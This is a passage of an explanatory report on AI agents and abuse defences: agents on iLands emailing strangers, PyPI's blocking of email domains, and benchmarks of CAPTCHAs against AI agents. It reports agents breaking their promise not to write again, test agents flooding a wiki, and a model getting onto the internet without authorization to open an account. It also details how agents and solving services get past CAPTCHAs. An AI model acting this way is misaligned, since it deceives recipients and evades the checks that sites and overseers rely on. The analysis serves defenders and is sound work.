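A rate limit on each agent helps the people who were getting few emails anyway. An agent that can send only one email will probably send it to the most likely customer, who is on every other agent's list too. Limiting how many emails each recipient can get works much better, and iLands could do this fairly easily for mail sent through its own system. The drawback for agents is that 139 of every 140 emails to the shortlist would never go out, and unless the platform picked the best one, the fastest agent's email would be the one sent. People with several public addresses would still get duplicates.

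The unsubscribe link, which Koebler confirmed was working, lets a recipient refuse either a single email or everything from iLands. Refusing everything would stop the emails, but recipients have to opt out themselves, and do it again for the next platform that emails them.

A stop-contact list would make one refusal apply to every agent, but the platform would have to do the blocking itself. When a member of Rascal's staff wrote back on 16 September with its policy against AI work, Valdris recorded that "*Rascal News* said no today". That note was in one agent's memory and would not by itself have stopped any other agent. Agents' own promises may not be reliable either, as SecurityLab reports that some agents said they would not write again without a reply and then did.

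Haakam, Michael and Adi, whose company AgentMail sells email inboxes for agents, tested a stricter design in which an agent that no person had yet claimed could email only its own human, and at most ten times a day. Jay suggests that agents should write only to people their owners would have contacted personally. That would restore some of the old limit on volume, though it depends on the owners' honesty.

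Smith's emails all came from the domain ilands.app, so recipients could catch them with one filter rule. This works only as long as the agents keep using an address that identifies the platform.

### Who is the sender?

Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists of spam sources, defines spam as email that is both unsolicited and bulk. Kgomo notes that a recipient can't tell from one tailored message whether it is part of a bulk mailing. The 5,000 emails a day that leave the platform in the example clearly look like bulk, but each agent's five different emails a day hardly do if every agent counts as a separate sender.

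The US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 has no such threshold. It allows unsolicited commercial email, but requires honest headers and subject lines, a postal address, and a clear way to opt out. Senders must honour opt-out requests within ten business days. Smith complained that iLands "does not respect CAN-SPAM laws". That is an annoyed recipient's opinion, but Razzlo's email, as Jay reproduces it, has neither a postal address nor opt-out instructions. Emails that only ask a philosopher about consciousness may fall outside the Act because they aren't commercial.

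The Act places most of these duties on whoever "initiates" a message, meaning a person who originates or transmits it, or who pays or induces someone else to do so. Several people can initiate the same message. Software is not a legal person, so the possible initiators are PawLogic and the agent's owner, who set up the agent but may never have seen the email.

The Act exempts "routine conveyance", meaning the automatic handling of messages for which another person chose the recipients or supplied the addresses. PawLogic might argue that it only transmitted the emails, but the exemption seems hard to claim if Tang is right that no human orchestrated them, because then no other person chose the recipients. A court might disagree. Who counts as the sender matters to recipients because an opt-out binds the sender it is addressed to. If each owner were a separate sender, someone on the shortlist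 might have to opt out up to 1,000 times.

Kgomo would like every message from an agent to include a verifiable statement of whose authority the agent acts under, what that authority allows, and who can stop the agent. Cryptographic signatures naming the agent's operator could provide part of this. Even iLands agents can't always tell who is behind a message, and favour_ilands found no public information connecting "Leo Ashford", a name from Smith's inbox, to any person or account.

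It is harder to know whom to complain to when agents don't say where they come from. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's test agents left about 18,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, or roughly 200 a day. A moderator had to clean up, and deleting that many posts one at a time, at ten seconds each, would take 50 hours. OpenAI disclosed the episode too late to help the moderator stop the posts at their source.

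### After the apology

The unsubscribe link appeared by 14 September, but the emails continued. Two days later, the author of the newsletter Things That Caught My Attention received what its sender called "one more letter". The newsletter's *Dan, stop encouraging it* (2026) reproduces the email, in which an 18-day-old agent that had so far made no sales offered to describe walks it had taken on Street View.

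iLands doesn't appear to have announced whether it adopted any of the measures that Tang said were under review. Its home page in late October sent mixed signals. It praised a songwriting agent for choosing "an open door over cold outreach", but it also featured Pip, an agent whose "one careful email" to the philosopher Henry Shevlin had led to a paid commission, and Zack Addy, who had written to the philosopher Toby Ord and become the platform's earliest verified earner of US dollars. A programme called First Paycheck encouraged agents to earn money outside the platform. Its first fully completed case was a $25 history of a railway tunnel.

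Some users want the financial pressure on agents reduced, for reasons other than unsolicited email. The undated *Petition for Meaningful Changes to iLands* says that some agents can't support themselves under the current system, and asks for ways to take part that don't require significant spending. If agents could stay active without outside income, they would have one less reason to email strangers.

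## The Python Package Index and the blocking of disposable email addresses

Recipients could filter out the iLands emails because they all came from one domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign. Many services similarly refuse sign-ups from email domains they distrust. Most honest applicants never notice this check. The Python Package Index (PyPI) has relied on it for years, and its administrators have described on their blog where it worked and where it failed.

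PyPI is the main public collection of add-on packages for the programming language Python. Anyone with an account can publish a package there, and programmers can install it with one command and run whatever code is inside. A fake account can therefore do far more damage than one that posts advertisements. In 2022 an attacker took over the package ctx, which people then downloaded 27,000 times, according to heise online's *PyPI takes action against domain hijacking and checks email addresses*. The security company ReversingLabs says the attacker's version was designed to steal passwords and access keys.

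### What a confirmation email proves

New PyPI users have to confirm an email address before they can do much. This shows only that the applicant can read mail at that address. A short script can fetch the email and open the link, so the applicant needn't be a person. According to Castle, a company that sells bot detection, some providers of disposable addresses offer interfaces for creating inboxes and collecting messages in bulk. Confirmation was already weak against programs before agents could read email, so agents change less here than they do with written applications.

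Douceur's point that somebody has to keep count also applies here, because a service that accepts any working address leaves the counting to email providers. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) acknowledges that this "delegates some of the responsibility of account security to the email provider". Gmail and Outlook at least try to stop people from opening thousands of accounts, but disposable-mail providers give inboxes to anyone who asks.

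Control of an email address can also change after it is confirmed. If a domain's owner lets it lapse, someone else can buy it, receive the password-reset emails and take over the account, as happened with the ctx package. PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) explains that the index now checks for expired domains. In about the first ten weeks, it removed the confirmed status of more than 1,800 addresses. Disposable addresses carry a similar risk because strangers can read many of the inboxes, so PyPI has a reason to refuse them even from honest users.

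Attackers can also abuse confirmation emails. In subscription bombing, an attacker enters a victim's address in hundreds of sign-up forms, and the resulting messages flood the victim's inbox. WeLiveSecurity's *Inbox flooded with sign-up messages?* (2026) describes a woman in Virginia who received hundreds in 24 hours, which hid her bank's warning about a fraudulent laptop purchase. Other attackers use the flood as a pretext. In *Free Tenants, Fake Help Desks*, McNeese (2026) describes an operator who flooded employees' inboxes and then contacted them on Microsoft Teams as "IT support", offering to fix the problem. In *Untraceable Email Cluster Bombs* (2003), Jakobsson and Menczer tested subscription bombing on their own accounts with a program that filled in about 116 forms a minute, and noted that requests for confirmation add to the flood. Blocking disposable addresses doesn't help, because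 the victim's address is genuine, and each service may receive only one request. A site can avoid contributing by requiring a CAPTCHA or a similar test before it sends any email.

### Lists of disposable domains

Until September 2026, PyPI recognized disposable addresses with two lists of domains, the public disposable-email-domains list and a private one that administrators extended whenever they discovered abuse. PyPI refused an address if its domain matched an entry on either list. The site also had a CAPTCHA and limits on how fast anyone could make requests, but PyPI's *Prohibiting Outlook email domains* (2024) ranked the lists among its most effective defences.

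Blocklists lag because new domains are cheap and nobody can list one before noticing it. Suppose an attacker pays $2 for a domain and uses it to open 50 accounts an hour. If the domain takes a week to reach the list, the attacker gets 8,400 accounts for about a fortieth of a cent each; if it takes an hour, 50 accounts at 4 cents each. If a check recognizes the domain at the first attempt, the attacker gets no accounts and loses the $2. Four cents an account would cut into an ordinary spammer's profit, but it probably wouldn't deter somebody who hopes to steal access keys from thousands of programmers.

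Some lists are better maintained than others. The maintainers of the public list PyPI uses warn that they can't guarantee every entry is still disposable, according to a description reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *List of disposable email domains*. Packagist's *ivolo/disposable-email-domains* carries a notice that the list is no longer maintained, though a service that copied it years ago may still be using it. Another list on GitHub combines several others and updates every 15 minutes, which keeps it current but means one list's mistake can quickly spread to the services that use the combined version.

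Even so, lists hinder attackers. Castle reports seeing many bots with Gmail addresses, but says that disposable addresses are still far cheaper and faster to use. A list that pushes attackers toward real mailboxes makes each attempt more expensive, provided that they have to pay for the mailboxes.

### The Outlook ban

On 16 June 2024, PyPI dealt with a malware campaign of more than 160 projects. The attackers had registered accounts with addresses at outlook.com and hotmail.com, Microsoft's free email services, as had those behind earlier campaigns of similar size. PyPI's administrators concluded that Microsoft was worse than other big providers at preventing bulk sign-ups. They believed attackers were using or hiring bot farms that could get Outlook accounts past Microsoft's checks.

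A domain list can either admit every Outlook user or block them all. PyPI banned the use of addresses at both domains to register new accounts, and stopped users from adding them to existing ones. The administrators hoped the ban would be temporary, but said it was the next step available with the staff and tools they had.

The email-bombing operator whom McNeese watched for eight weeks in mid-2026 learned the advantage of a big provider by trial and error. The operator began with cheap domains ending in ".top" and sent everything from one server, so identifying one domain exposed the next. After defenders blocked those, the operator bought domains that resembled a help desk's and gave each account a separate network. When defenders blocked those too, the operator stopped buying domains and opened free trial accounts for organizations on Microsoft 365, all under Microsoft's own domain, onmicrosoft.com.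 These took minutes to create and had no registration record or reputation for a filter to check.

Defenders could still block each organization by name, but only after it had contacted somebody. Microsoft has a setting, on by default, that blocks all trial organizations, but it didn't stop the messages, for reasons McNeese couldn't establish. The targeted company also declined to restrict outside contacts to an approved list because it considered this too disruptive, although PyPI had accepted the disruption when it faced much the same choice.

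PyPI's next ban on a whole email provider turned out to be based on a misunderstanding. In June 2025, somebody opened more than 250 accounts with addresses at inbox.ru, a Russian email service, including 207 within four hours. They then used the accounts to publish 1,525 projects that contained no code. A list of disposable domains would not have caught this, because inbox.ru is an ordinary provider. The administrators learned of it on 8 July, nearly a month after the first account appeared, when a user reported that Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model had recommended a project that didn't exist. Attackers can exploit such recommendations by publishing malware under a name that models tend to suggest. PyPI removed the projects and banned inbox.ru.

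PyPI's *inbox.ru Domain Prohibition Follow-up* (2025) reports that the security team of the company that owns inbox.ru had created the accounts. The team wanted to prevent attacks on the company's own systems, apparently by occupying package names before an attacker could. The company apologized, and PyPI lifted the ban within three weeks. Until then, inbox.ru's customers could not register because of their provider's actions. The episode also shows a weakness in relying on email providers to limit how many addresses each person has, since a provider can create as many addresses as it likes on its own domain.

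### Checking individual addresses

In September 2026, PyPI began sending each address that passed its lists to UserCheck, a company that donated its service. If UserCheck identifies the whole domain as disposable, PyPI automatically adds the domain to its own list and refuses later addresses there without consulting UserCheck again. If only the address is disposable, PyPI refuses only that address. On 16 October, PyPI's *Checking email reputation, and allowing Outlook again* (2026) announced that people could again register with outlook.com and hotmail.com addresses, 28 months after the ban began.

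Individual addresses need checking because some temporary-mail services give out throwaway addresses on domains that also carry normal mail. According to UserCheck's *Disposable Email Checker*, the company finds new services by scanning the internet and analyzing every domain its customers submit, and it updates its database daily. An attacker who uses a new domain against one customer may therefore find it blocked at another. The change also means that nobody at PyPI has to investigate and list each domain by hand. PyPI's administrators consider this speed important "in the new age of autonomous exploits", although they haven't linked any of the campaigns described here to AI agents.

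In roughly the first month, PyPI blocked 62 disposable domains and refused more than 120 attempts to use a disposable address on an otherwise valid domain. The vast majority of addresses passed. The check finds things the old lists missed, but these results are weak evidence of how much abuse it prevents. An attacker using one ordinary Gmail address, or a thousand, would pass and be counted as a success. Some of the refused attempts probably came from honest people, and one person may have tried several times. More than 120 attempts in a month is also only about four a day, whereas the inbox.ru team opened 207 accounts in an afternoon. Either nobody ran a similar campaign with disposable addresses on valid domains that month, or the check didn't recognize the addresses.

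The figures are even less informative about Outlook. PyPI checks its own lists first, so while the ban lasted, those lists should have blocked Outlook addresses before they reached UserCheck. The first month therefore tested the new check on almost every provider except Outlook, which the check was meant to make safe to allow again.

UserCheck may also fail to stop a repeat of 2024. The attackers then used accounts from bot farms, which are real mailboxes at a real provider, and UserCheck looks for disposable addresses. The company acknowledges that people can get past it with a real Gmail account or a newly registered domain. A farmed Outlook account may well get past too, unless it has some other trace that UserCheck recognizes. PyPI could find out by counting the accounts it later removes for abuse, by email provider, before and after 16 October. If Outlook's share rises sharply, the ban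 was stopping abuse that the new check misses.

PyPI refuses disposable addresses. UserCheck suggests the milder approach of letting doubtful accounts in but withholding their trial credit, or asking for more proof before they do anything sensitive. A package index could similarly let someone register but delay their first publication until a moderator has reviewed it. This would suit a small index better than a large one, because manual review would wear out a large index's moderators, as manual approval does Mastodon's.

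### People who get blocked by mistake

The Outlook ban affected many people who had done nothing wrong. Anyone whose only address was at Outlook or Hotmail had to open one elsewhere before joining PyPI, though existing PyPI accounts could continue. Opening another address is free and takes a few minutes, so the ban didn't hinder attackers much either.

Other services also refuse addresses from ordinary email providers, sometimes with unclear error messages. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *One Email, Many Faces*, tested sign-up on 18 popular platforms with addresses from 28 email providers. Adobe refused Runbox, a Norwegian provider. Vimeo rejected addresses at qq.com and sina.com, two big Chinese providers, and asked for "a valid email address", which could lead a user to look for a typing error. X did not deliver confirmation emails to several Chinese providers. Nobody seems to have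 measured how often disposable-address lists block real people, so most of the other evidence is individual complaints.

Many of these complaints come from people who use email aliases, which are lasting extra addresses that forward to their real inbox. Many providers let users make one by adding a plus sign and a word to their usual address. Krebs on Security (2022) recommends a separate alias for each site to detect breaches and fight spam, since the alias on a message shows which site the user gave it to.

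Wu and colleagues collected 2.1 million public email addresses from GitHub, where programmers share code, and npm, a package index for JavaScript. About 14% were aliases, and 97.92% of those were the only address found for their inbox, which the researchers took as a sign that people were using them legitimately to protect their privacy. But one Gmail user used aliases to open 139 npm accounts, which published 3,904 spam packages in ten days.

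Cloudflare refused every address with a plus sign. If the aliases in this sample are typical, banning all aliases would block about 47 apparently innocent addresses for each one that might belong to somebody with several accounts. A better approach would be to identify the inbox behind each alias and limit the number of accounts per inbox, which would have stopped nearly all of the 139 accounts without inconveniencing most alias users.

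Wu and colleagues published a tool that recognizes when different versions of an email address belong to the same inbox, covering the 28 providers they studied. Each provider needs its own rules. Gmail ignores dots in a username but Outlook doesn't, so applying Gmail's rule to Outlook would treat two people whose addresses differ only by a dot as one person. In their tests, PyPI treated every version as a new address, even when only the capitalization differed. UserCheck doesn't classify addresses with plus signs or extra dots as disposable, so the new check probably doesn't catch them either.

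Forwarding services such as SimpleLogin and addy.io offer aliases that hide the user's real address, so a site can't tell whether two aliases belong to the same person. Sites often treat these aliases as disposable. One user reports in *I am unable to register for a free Discourse site* that Discourse, which makes forum software, refused an addy.io alias and one from Mozilla's forwarding service but accepted a Proton Mail address with a plus sign. According to a post in *ProtonMail and SimpleLogin usually mistaken as disposable mail*, one public list of disposable domains included Proton Mail's main domains, and a computer forum blocked every SimpleLogin domain because of an outside checker.

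The forwarding services object to being classed as disposable. SimpleLogin points out that users need an account, that aliases last until the user deletes them, and that its terms forbid registering several accounts on the same service. SimpleLogin also contacts sites that block it and offers users a template letter of complaint. addy.io promises similar help in *Report a website that is blocking addy.io alias domains*. Both companies also suggest using a custom domain, which is a paid feature at SimpleLogin. This works because the site doesn't recognize the domain, so an attacker can do the same. List maintainers don't always side with the sites. When somebody on GitHub asked for simplelogin.com to be listed as disposable, the person who replied doubted that aliases which require registration qualify.

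A site that trusts SimpleLogin's terms relies on SimpleLogin to keep count of people, just as PyPI relied on Microsoft, and can't easily check whether SimpleLogin enforces those terms. Still, an alias user remains reachable, unlike the user of an abandoned inbox, so the two deserve different treatment. UserCheck reports forwarding addresses separately from disposable ones, which should allow SimpleLogin users to join PyPI. But UserCheck's WordPress plugin lets site owners block forwarding services, and even all of Gmail and Yahoo.

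A block can also affect existing users. In *When a service won't accept your addy.io or simplelogin email*, one user describes an alias that had worked for years until confirmation codes stopped arriving. The user suspected a new block, and could change the address only because they were still logged in to the company's app. Another user in the thread reports losing accounts this way. A service could avoid this by applying stricter rules only to new accounts, as PyPI did with Outlook.

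Apple nearly made its own email aliases much easier to block. Addresses from its Hide My Email feature end in icloud.com, like those of ordinary Apple customers, so a site can't block the aliases without also blocking those customers. In June 2026, Apple announced that new aliases would move to a separate domain, private.icloud.com. MacRumors' *Apple's New Hide My Email Domain Makes It Easier to Block iCloud* (2026) pointed out that sites could then ban the aliases alone. In Daring Fireball's *New Domain for Sign In With Apple and iCloud+ Hide My Email* (2026), John Gruber argued that a site would do this only to misuse people's real addresses. That goes too far. One MacRumors reader had more than 300 aliases, and a service that gives every new account a free month has a legitimate reason to care how many aliases one person can use.

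Apple dropped this part of the plan in August, according to iClarified's *Apple Reverses Hide My Email Domain Change After Pushback* (2026). PPC Land (2026) notes that the aliases people get when they sign in to a site with an Apple account will still move to a new domain, but those already had a separate, recognizable domain. Hide My Email users therefore keep the same protection that bot farms using Outlook addresses had, because blocking their domain also blocks many other people.

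People who use truly disposable addresses aren't all abusers either. Privacy International's *A guide to making use of disposable email addresses* recommends them for sites users don't trust, to protect against data brokers and leaks. UserCheck says that some people use them out of habit and will switch when asked, so a clear error message may be enough.

### Sharing addresses with the checker

PyPI checks addresses against its older lists on its own computers. The new check sends the addresses that pass to another company, UserCheck. Most of these belong to honest people, because the lists have already rejected the known disposable domains. According to UserCheck's *Privacy Policy* (2025), the company records the addresses customers submit, along with network addresses, browser details and times. The network address is probably that of PyPI's server rather than the applicant's, since PyPI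 makes the request. UserCheck keeps these logs in raw form for 90 days, so it may have a record of who tried to join PyPI during that time. It then anonymizes the logs and keeps them for analysis.

A service can share less by sending only the domain, as UserCheck's WordPress plugin can, though the company says that the full address gives more accurate results. Castle recommends signals that a service can check itself, such as which server receives a domain's mail, the domain's registration records and the content of its website. Neither approach can distinguish one Outlook address from another, which PyPI needed to do to lift the ban. PyPI could send full addresses only for large providers and check smaller domains itself, but that would mainly benefit people with unusual domains, because UserCheck would still receive the address of everyone who registers with Gmail or Outlook.

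## CAPTCHAs tested against AI agents

Many services, including PyPI, use a CAPTCHA to check whether a person or a program is filling in the sign-up form, which an email check can't show. Luis von Ahn and three colleagues coined the name in 2000, as short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In a 2003 paper, they defined a CAPTCHA as a program that can set and mark tests that most people pass and current computer programs fail. Such a test relies on a problem that AI researchers haven't solved, much as a cipher relies on a hard problem in mathematics, so anyone who writes a program that passes it reliably has advanced AI.

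Von Ahn and colleagues counted this as a benefit, since either the test keeps programs out or defeating it advances science. But a website operator gains little from the scientific advance, and the word "current" in the definition means that no CAPTCHA lasts forever. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) traces the technique to 1997, when the search engine AltaVista began showing distorted text to people who submitted web addresses. Once programs could read distorted text, designers moved on to photographs and then to small games. The most common CAPTCHA today usually has no puzzle.

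### Three designs

The main designs measure different things, but in each, a script from the CAPTCHA provider runs in the visitor's browser and produces a short-lived token. The site's server sends this token to the provider, which replies with a verdict.

A visible puzzle tests whether the visitor can find the right answer, such as every square that contains a bus. Some puzzles also record how the visitor clicks and drags. hCaptcha works this way, though it can also run without showing anything. Google's reCAPTCHA v2 often starts with a checkbox and adds a grid of pictures only if its background checks are inconclusive.

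Google's reCAPTCHA v3 gives each visit a hidden risk score between 0 and 1, based on how closely it resembles visits by ordinary people. A score of 1 means that the visitor is probably a person. Most sites set the threshold at 0.5, but each decides how to handle low scores, for example by refusing the visitor, showing a puzzle or asking for another proof. Google keeps its scoring secret, although von Ahn and colleagues put "public" in the name CAPTCHA because they wanted a test that stayed secure even if everyone knew how it worked.

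The third design checks the browser environment. Cloudflare's Turnstile runs small tests in the background to see whether the browser is genuine or shows signs of automation, without testing the visitor's skill. When Cloudflare introduced Turnstile in 2022, it reported that the average time a visitor spent on a challenge fell from 32 seconds to about one.

In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) looked for CAPTCHA products on about 350,000 popular home pages and found at least one on 35,786. Of those, 67% used reCAPTCHA v3, 25% reCAPTCHA v2, 5% Turnstile and 3% hCaptcha. The real totals must be higher, because many sites have a CAPTCHA only on their sign-up or login page. Still, only a minority of sites with CAPTCHAs now seem to use picture puzzles.

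### People who solve CAPTCHAs for money

Long before AI agents existed, attackers could get past any CAPTCHA by paying someone to solve it. A solved CAPTCHA shows that a person was involved, but not that this person is opening the account. Making CAPTCHAs harder for computers doesn't prevent this, because the paid solver is human.

Solving services cap what a puzzle can cost an attacker. Earlier measurements cited in *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) put human solving at 0.5 to 2 cents per challenge, with 80–90% of answers correct at the first attempt. The seven services that Ousat and colleagues tested in 2026 charged between $0.10 and $5 per thousand solutions, or at most half a cent each. Some returned answers in under ten seconds, which suggests software. Others took 40 to 90 seconds, which would fit human workers, though customers can't tell whether a person or a program solved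 the puzzle.

Ousat and colleagues built their own test pages and made 100 attempts with each service on each type of CAPTCHA it supported:

| CAPTCHA | Services offering it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2 | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| Turnstile | 6 of 7 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, easy | 2 of 7 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, hard | 2 of 7 | 58% and 100% |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 7 of 7 | 0–63%, 23% on average |

The hidden score held up best, probably because it depends on the visitor's whole session, and a solution produced elsewhere carries little of that session with it. Even with the failures, each pass costs only about 2 cents, at the top price of half a cent per attempt and the average success rate of 23%. That is an annoyance for the spammer in the first section, whose accounts are worth 10 cents each, but negligible for somebody who wants to put malware on PyPI.

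Whether AI can solve CAPTCHAs therefore matters less than it might seem. Even a puzzle that defeated every model would add only a cent or so to the price of an account. For a while, AI was the more expensive option. In late 2025, Wang and colleagues estimated that a leading model cost up to 10 cents per success on the puzzles it handled well, and far more on the others. An agent's advantage is convenience, since it is already on the page filling in the form. If it can also solve the puzzle, the operator needs no outside service.

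### The Proof of Human benchmark

A benchmark called Proof of Human, published in October 2026, tested detection systems against agents directly. It set five systems against three AI agents and two scripted bots, with 20 trials for each pairing. These are the shares of the agents' runs that three of the systems detected:

| System | First agent | Second agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| hCaptcha | 16% | 0% | 6% |
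| Cloudflare Turnstile | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 95% | 100% | 72% |

reCAPTCHA v3 appears to be very good at spotting current AI agents, but it missed every run of a disguised scripted bot, which is an older kind of program.

Many agents drive an ordinary browser, which may explain Turnstile's zeros. A test of whether the browser is genuine may correctly accept the browser and so let the agent in.

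With only 20 trials per agent, a score of zero is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 14%, because a system with that rate would still miss 20 runs in a row about one time in twenty. The evidence on Turnstile is stronger because it missed all three agents. If the agents are similar enough to count together, Turnstile missed nearly 60 runs, which puts the upper limit on its detection rate at about 5%. Some runs also seem to be missing from the results, since 20 trials can only give multiples of 5%. The percentages that aren't multiples of 5 would fit 3 detections in 19 runs, 1 in 18 and 13 in 18.

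A bigger problem is that all the visitors were programs, so the benchmark didn't measure false positives. A system that flagged every visitor would have got a perfect score. Without a test on people, nobody can say whether reCAPTCHA v3 detected the agents or was just stricter with everyone.

The tester, Roundtable, also sells a competing detection system, Proof of Human, which came first in an earlier round with over 86% of bots detected. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* describes that round, in which simple scripts, browser automation tools and AI agents filled in a sign-up form and did four other tasks. It lists the lack of human testers as a limitation. It also says that hCaptcha's score overstated its performance, because many agents refused to attempt a puzzle, which counted as a detection, although most could easily solve one when they tried.

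Roundtable's accounts of reCAPTCHA v3 conflict. *Proof of Human* says that v3 fails to detect agents in real browsers, and gives OpenAI's Operator as an example, but v3 caught most agents in the October benchmark. Google may have improved the product in between, but the test set-up could also explain the difference. Ousat and colleagues ran the same agents on the same task and website in different browser set-ups. reCAPTCHA v3 rejected two of the agents in all 20 trials in some set-ups, but admitted each of them in at least 18 of 20 trials in another. A detection rate for "agents" therefore means little without details of the browser they used.

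Results also varied a lot among the six ready-made agents that Ousat and colleagues tested without modification. Only one consistently got past reCAPTCHA v3. Manus, a commercial agent, failed all 20 attempts on every defence, and Perplexity's Comet declined to fill in the login forms at all. Refusals like Comet's protect sites from casual misuse, but a determined spammer will pick another agent.

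### Academic benchmarks, 2025 and 2026

University researchers have mostly tested visible puzzles. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 225 puzzles of 20 types, including sliders, jigsaws and counting tasks. It leaves out distorted text and simple picture classification as too easy for software. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best agent, running OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40%, and GPT-4o solved less than 6%.

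Seven months later, Wang and colleagues tested seven models on 18 types of puzzle from the same collection. They sent each model the picture and instructions and graded its reply, so the models didn't have to operate a web page. GPT-5 scored highest, at 61%.

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) returned to live pages and tested eight models on ten types of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74%, GPT-5.4 70% and Qwen-Max, the lowest scorer, 9%. In a stricter version of eight of the types, a correct answer counted only if the record of clicks and drags also fitted the way a person would solve the puzzle. On these types, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 24% and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 71% to 45%, which was the highest score under the stricter rule.

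*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents 27 new types of CAPTCHA designed to confuse agents. Some spread the necessary information over time, so no single screenshot contains the answer. Others depend on shadows, reflections or exact counts. Leading models solved less than 10% of the new puzzles, although they scored up to 100% on some older ones.

| Study | Puzzles | Best model | Success rate |
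|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, May 2025 | 20 types on live pages | o3 | 40% |
| Wang and colleagues, December 2025 | 18 types as pictures | GPT-5 | 61% |
| Liu and colleagues, February 2026 | 27 new types on live pages | several | under 10% |
| Song and colleagues, June 2026 | 10 types on live pages | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% |
| The same, with behaviour checked | 8 types on live pages | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% |

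The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the puzzles and the software around the models differ. The figure for the new puzzles is also low partly because Liu and colleagues tested candidate types on models and people, and kept those that only the people found easy. That is a sensible way to design a CAPTCHA, but it guarantees a low score at the start and gives little indication of how long that will last. Bingo, an older type that asks the visitor to swap two pictures to complete a row, was in the 2025 collection, where agents did poorly overall. By early 2026, models were solving 80–90% of such puzzles.

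Behavioural checks may not keep agents out for much longer. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with the same standard agent software, GPT-5.4 passed 11% of behaviour-checked puzzles and GPT-5.5 passed 67%. Researchers wrote the rules for the checks in both studies, and commercial detectors may be better or worse.

### Why a strong model can get stuck

*AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, September 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 got onto the internet without authorization during a test, tried to open a PyPI account, and spent much of a 1,022-page transcript on the CAPTCHA. The model had to pick out the odd shape and went over the same images until the challenge expired, according to a description quoted in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026).

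This can be consistent with a 90% success rate, because an average covers many types of puzzle and a model can be nearly perfect on one type and poor on another. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the slider puzzles in the HLL benchmark but only 56% of those that required clicking icons in order. GPT-5.4 solved 98% of the puzzles about choosing pictures by category and 25% of the icon puzzles.

Retries widen the gap. If a model solves a type of puzzle with probability p, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

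1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts are independent, three of them raise a 40% success rate to 78% and a 60% rate to 94%. An attacker would consider either puzzle beaten. But a model that always misreads a certain type of puzzle will keep failing if the site keeps showing it that type. An attacker with a thousand sign-ups to make would then probably switch to another site or a paid solver.

Models can also correctly describe how to solve a puzzle and still get it wrong. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5 to mark the end of a car's route on a drawing. It correctly described how to follow the route, but chose a point more than 700 pixels from the right one. On another puzzle, it had to add up the numbers on top of several dice. It explained the rule and correctly added the numbers it listed, but it had misread the dice, so it got 92 instead of 69.

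Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Liu and colleagues found that on older puzzles, agents tended to do worse on the types where they reasoned most, probably because they reason at length when they are already having difficulty. *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a clearer case. A strong model overrode the correct answer supplied by a simple script and lost 20 points, while weaker models used the script's answer.

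In tests by Ousat and colleagues, the agents that did well on hCaptcha and reCAPTCHA v2 came with their own CAPTCHA-solving systems. Other agents could find the puzzle on the page but couldn't complete it. News reports about whether "AI agents" can beat CAPTCHAs may therefore differ because some describe a model with a specialized solving tool and others describe a model alone.

### What CAPTCHAs cost people

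People find CAPTCHAs harder than their designers intended. In a study published in 2023, Andrew Searles, Gene Tsudik and colleagues asked 1,400 people to solve several common types. People solved distorted-text CAPTCHAs correctly 50% to 84% of the time and took roughly 9 to 15 seconds, while programs were right nearly every time and took less than a second.

A test with these results rejects people more often than bots. Suppose that 5% of applicants are bots, all the bots pass, and 70% of people pass at the first attempt. Bots then make up 7% of those who pass, so the test has slightly increased their share. The people who failed can try again, but the test has delayed only them.

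Newer puzzles do better in this respect. In Open CaptchaWorld, people succeeded 93.3% of the time, so about one attempt in fifteen failed. In a small study by Liu and colleagues, people solved nearly all of the new puzzles. Research participants may be more patient, though, than someone trying to buy a train ticket on a phone.

Blind users face a more basic problem, because screen readers, which read pages aloud, rely on written descriptions of pictures. A picture puzzle can't include a useful description, since a program could read it too. The usual alternative is a recording of words or numbers to type in, often with added noise. Ousat and colleagues note that ordinary speech recognition software has defeated such recordings. The provider therefore has to choose between a recording that programs can understand and one that many people can't. Somebody who is both deaf and blind can't use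 either the picture or the recording.

Dragging a jigsaw piece to an exact spot is hard for a person with a tremor, and a time limit is hard for anybody who reads slowly. These features also make puzzles hard for agents. Wang and colleagues recommend puzzles that need precise clicks, the right order and careful counting, and they cut models' success on one animal puzzle from over 95% to zero by requiring precise clicking and counting. Some of the new designs by Liu and colleagues are timed. A site that adopts such a puzzle should probably test it with disabled users first and give people who can't solve it another way in, such as writing to a moderator.

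Hidden scoring avoids the puzzle, which is an improvement for many disabled people. But somebody who uses only a keyboard leaves no mouse movements to analyze, and dictation software can enter a whole sentence at once, much as some agents do. These visitors might get low scores for reasons they can't see or correct. None of these benchmarks tested whether this happens, and that question deserves more attention than more slider puzzles.

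### What hidden scoring collects

A hidden score requires information about the visitor, not just an answer to a puzzle. Rijo lists cursor movements, scrolling, typing rhythm, the type of device, the reputation of the network address and the browser's fingerprint, the combination of settings that helps tell it apart from others. Google can also use any of its own cookies that it finds in the browser from earlier visits to its services, so the score can draw on more than what happens on the sign-up page.

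The site collects this information from everyone, most of whom would never have aroused suspicion. Some people also deliberately make themselves harder to score by blocking cookies or browsing in a private window. They may well look more like bots and face extra checks. It isn't clear how often this happens, because the published tests used agents and bots rather than people.

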